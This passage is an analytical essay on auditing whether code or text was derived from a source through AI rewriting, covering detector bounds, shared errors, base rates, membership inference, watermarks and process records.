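A detector's results put a floor under TV but no ceiling on it. Rearranged, the AUROC bound becomes

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

In Launder-Bench, UniXcoder's AUROC of 0.661 implies a TV of at least 0.18 between derived and independent pairs, and its 0.834 on Java projects that stayed in Java implies at least 0.42. The true values could be much higher, because a better detector might find differences that UniXcoder missed. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to origin. For example, token-set Jaccard would have reached an AUROC of 0.712 if the researchers had reversed its ranking, probably because of differences in project size.

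Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as language models improve. They sorted tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's name, and found that the output of larger GPT-2 models was closer to human text. But merging tokens can hide differences and never creates them, so the TV between the original texts may be far larger than they measured. The experiment also compared AI text with human text, so it doesn't estimate how much trace of a particular source a better model would leave in a rewrite.

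According to Sadasivan and colleagues, John Kirchenbauer and others objected that a model can produce only a limited set of texts, because it picks its tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that expands a short starting number into a long series that looks random. A person would almost never write one of these texts, so the true total variation distance (TV) between model and human text is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could exploit this in a feasible amount of time without the starting number. In practice, the limit therefore depends on the differences a detector can compute.

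TV also depends on which independent works *Q* contains. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors of AI text wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. A later study of detectors built for one standardised writing test reported near-perfect results and no sign of this bias. In a provenance audit, the choice for *Q* is often between independent work by people and independent work by a model. This choice matters because GPT-4's separate solutions to student assignments were more alike than the students' own.

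### Rewrites that leave something behind

The second premise is that a rewriter can change everything that function does not determine, but real rewriters often change less. When Moumoula and colleagues asked Qwen 3.7 Plus for new names and a line-by-line rewrite in the same file layout, it returned a version that JPlag scored as 99.5% similar to the original. Even when the request was for a new architecture, most rewrites scored above the range for unrelated projects. The fingerprint of retained details helped mainly with the rewrites that already scored above that range.

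A similarity check is worth running because it can catch incomplete rewrites, careless copying is common, and the check takes little effort. But a publisher who makes several rewrites and releases only the one with the lowest similarity score has already discarded the incomplete ones.

### Shared errors

The third premise is the weakest, because the argument uses "function" in two senses. Suppose Ana's code mistakenly skips the last number in the list. If "function" means everything the code does, a faithful rewrite also skips the last number but independent work doesn't, so the third premise is false. If "function" means only the task the code serves, the third premise is more plausible. But then a rewriter has to recognise and correct the mistake, and every other accidental behaviour in the source, before the rewrite is free of traces.

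A rewriter who checks the new version against the old one's outputs will tend to preserve such accidents. Behavioural tests can constrain even a program's names and text strings. When Hu and colleagues edited these in 20 of their finished rewrites, every edit broke at least one test. The original's developers may have chosen some of those names and strings arbitrarily, though others may come from a public standard.

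The value of a shared error depends on how rarely independent authors make it. With made-up numbers, suppose that one independent version in 200 skips the last number, and that half of all rewrites keep the mistake. The likelihood ratio is then

0.5 / 0.005 = 100.

An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance that the second program derived from Ana's would raise it to about 92% on finding the mistake there. If the mistake is absent, the chance falls only to about 5%, since half the rewrites would correct it. There seem to be no published figures for how often AI rewrites keep their source's mistakes, so an auditor can't yet replace the 0.5 with a measurement.

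A second shared error with the same ratio would raise the combined ratio to 10,000, but only if the two errors arise independently. If one misunderstanding causes several mistakes, they should count as one.

Two works can also share an error without either deriving from the other. Two programmers may copy the same faulty example from a tutorial, or a model may make the same mistake twice. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on combining reports from many AI agents, notes that apparently independent documents can share an unrecorded source. The auditor should look for the error in independent programs, in public examples and in fresh solutions by the same model. The source's version history can also help. If Ana's function had the mistake only between March and May, a program that shares it probably derives from one of those versions or from a copy of one.

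### What many outputs can reveal

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a difference too small to detect in one work can become obvious across many. If an auditor has *n* independent samples that all come from *P* or all from *Q*, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 as *n* grows, provided that *P* and *Q* differ at all.

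The habit found in 55% of derived works and 45% of independent ones illustrates how fast this happens. The auditor counts how many of the *n* works have it:

| Number of works | TV between the collections | Share of derived collections caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.68 | about 37% |
| 1,000 | over 0.99 | over 99.9% |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving the total variation distance (TV) quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC for AI text rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the scores follow a bell curve, adding a second independent text would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else about the set-up probably contributed.

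Sadasivan and colleagues answer that sentences in one document are correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do calculate that more samples are needed when the samples are dependent. Correlation is a serious problem for software because the files of a rewritten project come from the same agent, instructions and architecture. A hundred files may provide only as much evidence as a few independent samples.

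The samples must also share an origin. If only a tenth of a developer's programs derive from Ana's work, the average difference falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many programs. A positive result would show that some of the programs derive from her work, but not which ones.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text one such test needs to show that the text came from a particular model or a modified version of it. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text, so their output should share more eight-token runs with late training texts than with early ones. If the developer shuffled the training texts at random, unrelated writing can match that order only by chance. The test therefore has a known false positive rate, as does a test for a randomly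 chosen planted mark.

For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the typical *p*-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of output, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. A second method needs far less text but requires the developer to repeat the end of training several times with the training texts in a different order. The auditor then checks whether the disputed text is more probable under the real model than under the repeats. With two existing repeats of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical *p*-value of 0.001, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. Both methods identify the model that wrote a text but not the source that the model used.

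### From a random search to a specific suspicion

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 pairs of projects, of which 1% are derived, using a detector with UniXcoder's true positive rate of 2.3% and false positive rate of 0.4% in Launder-Bench.

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | 100 | about 2 |
| Independent | 9,900 | about 40 |

Only about one flag in 18 is correct, and the detector misses 98 of the 100 derived pairs. Even with a much better detector, most flags in such a search would be wrong. In an example by Schnell, a detector of AI-written essays has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, but when 1% of the essays are AI-written, only 16% of its flags are correct.

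An auditor who starts from a specific suspicion is in a different position, because the probability of derivation is already higher before the detector runs. A flag multiplies the odds by 2.3/0.4, or about 5.8, whatever they were:

| Probability of derivation before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.98% |
| 10% | 39% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 49.5% |

The last column shows why such a detector can't clear anyone. It misses nearly all derived pairs, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence against derivation. The ratio of 5.8 is also uncertain, because it seems to be based on only ten flagged derived pairs.

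The suspicion has to come from evidence other than similarity. A programmer might have downloaded the source a week before releasing a competing program, or a former employee might have worked on the competing program. If the auditor became suspicious because the two programs looked alike, a high similarity score adds little, and multiplying the odds by 5.8 would count the same evidence twice.

Starting from one named source also limits the number of comparisons. If an auditor compares an independent project with 500 others, and each comparison has a separate 0.4% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%. If the auditor then reports a match without mentioning the other 499 comparisons, the evidence looks far stronger than it is.

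### Evidence from outside the output

The first premise assumes the auditor has only the finished work, but many auditors can get more evidence. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person and can choose each question after hearing the last answer. A teacher can likewise ask Chloe why her function returns zero, or ask her to extend it to a new case. Her answers are new evidence, so the bound for the finished function no longer applies. They can show whether she understands the code, though she could understand it and still have copied it.

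The kinds of evidence discussed so far differ in what the auditor must have:

| Evidence | Candidate source | Full corpus | Model access | Advance planting | Process records | What a clear positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Yes | No | No | No | No | Copying, if independent works on the same task score lower |
| Shared errors | Yes | No | No | No | No | Copying, or a common source |
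| Style | No, but samples by each possible author | No | No | No | No | Who, or which model, wrote the work |
| Search for a source | No | Yes | No | No | No | A candidate for closer comparison |
| Search of a model's saved outputs | No | Yes, all its outputs | No | No | No | The model produced the text |
| Extraction | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | The model memorised the text |
| Membership inference | Yes | No | Yes, usually with probabilities | No | No | The model trained on the text |
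| Influence estimates | No | Yes, the training data | Yes, with parameters | No | No | Which training texts made the output more likely |
| Marks planted in a source | Yes, the marked text | No | Yes | Yes | No | The model trained on marked text |
| Watermark in a model's output | No, but the key | No | No | Yes | No | The marked model wrote the text |
| Order of training texts | No | Yes, the training data | Only for the version that repeats training | No | Yes, the training order | A particular model, or one built from it, wrote the text |
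| Session log | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | What the agent read and when |

A watermark has to be planted in a text before anyone needs it. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) proves that a reader can recover from a text only the information put there during generation. It also finds a range of lengths at which a text can be long enough to show that it is watermarked but too short to show which watermark it carries. The length needed for identification grows with the logarithm of the number of possible marks, so a company that gives every user a separate mark needs longer texts to identify the user.

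Process records are the most direct evidence of derivation, but the person under suspicion often holds them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* notes that people who want to appear independent can suppress or falsify these records, and that even truthful records can't rule out every hidden common source. A digital signature helps an auditor detect later changes to a record, but Schnell points out that it doesn't establish that the record was true or complete when it was signed.

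Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. According to its documentation, one of the Pythia models, which researchers often use to study training, was trained on a deduplicated version of the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gives to training texts with the order of those texts in the training data, and found strong evidence that it had been trained on the version with duplicates (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰).
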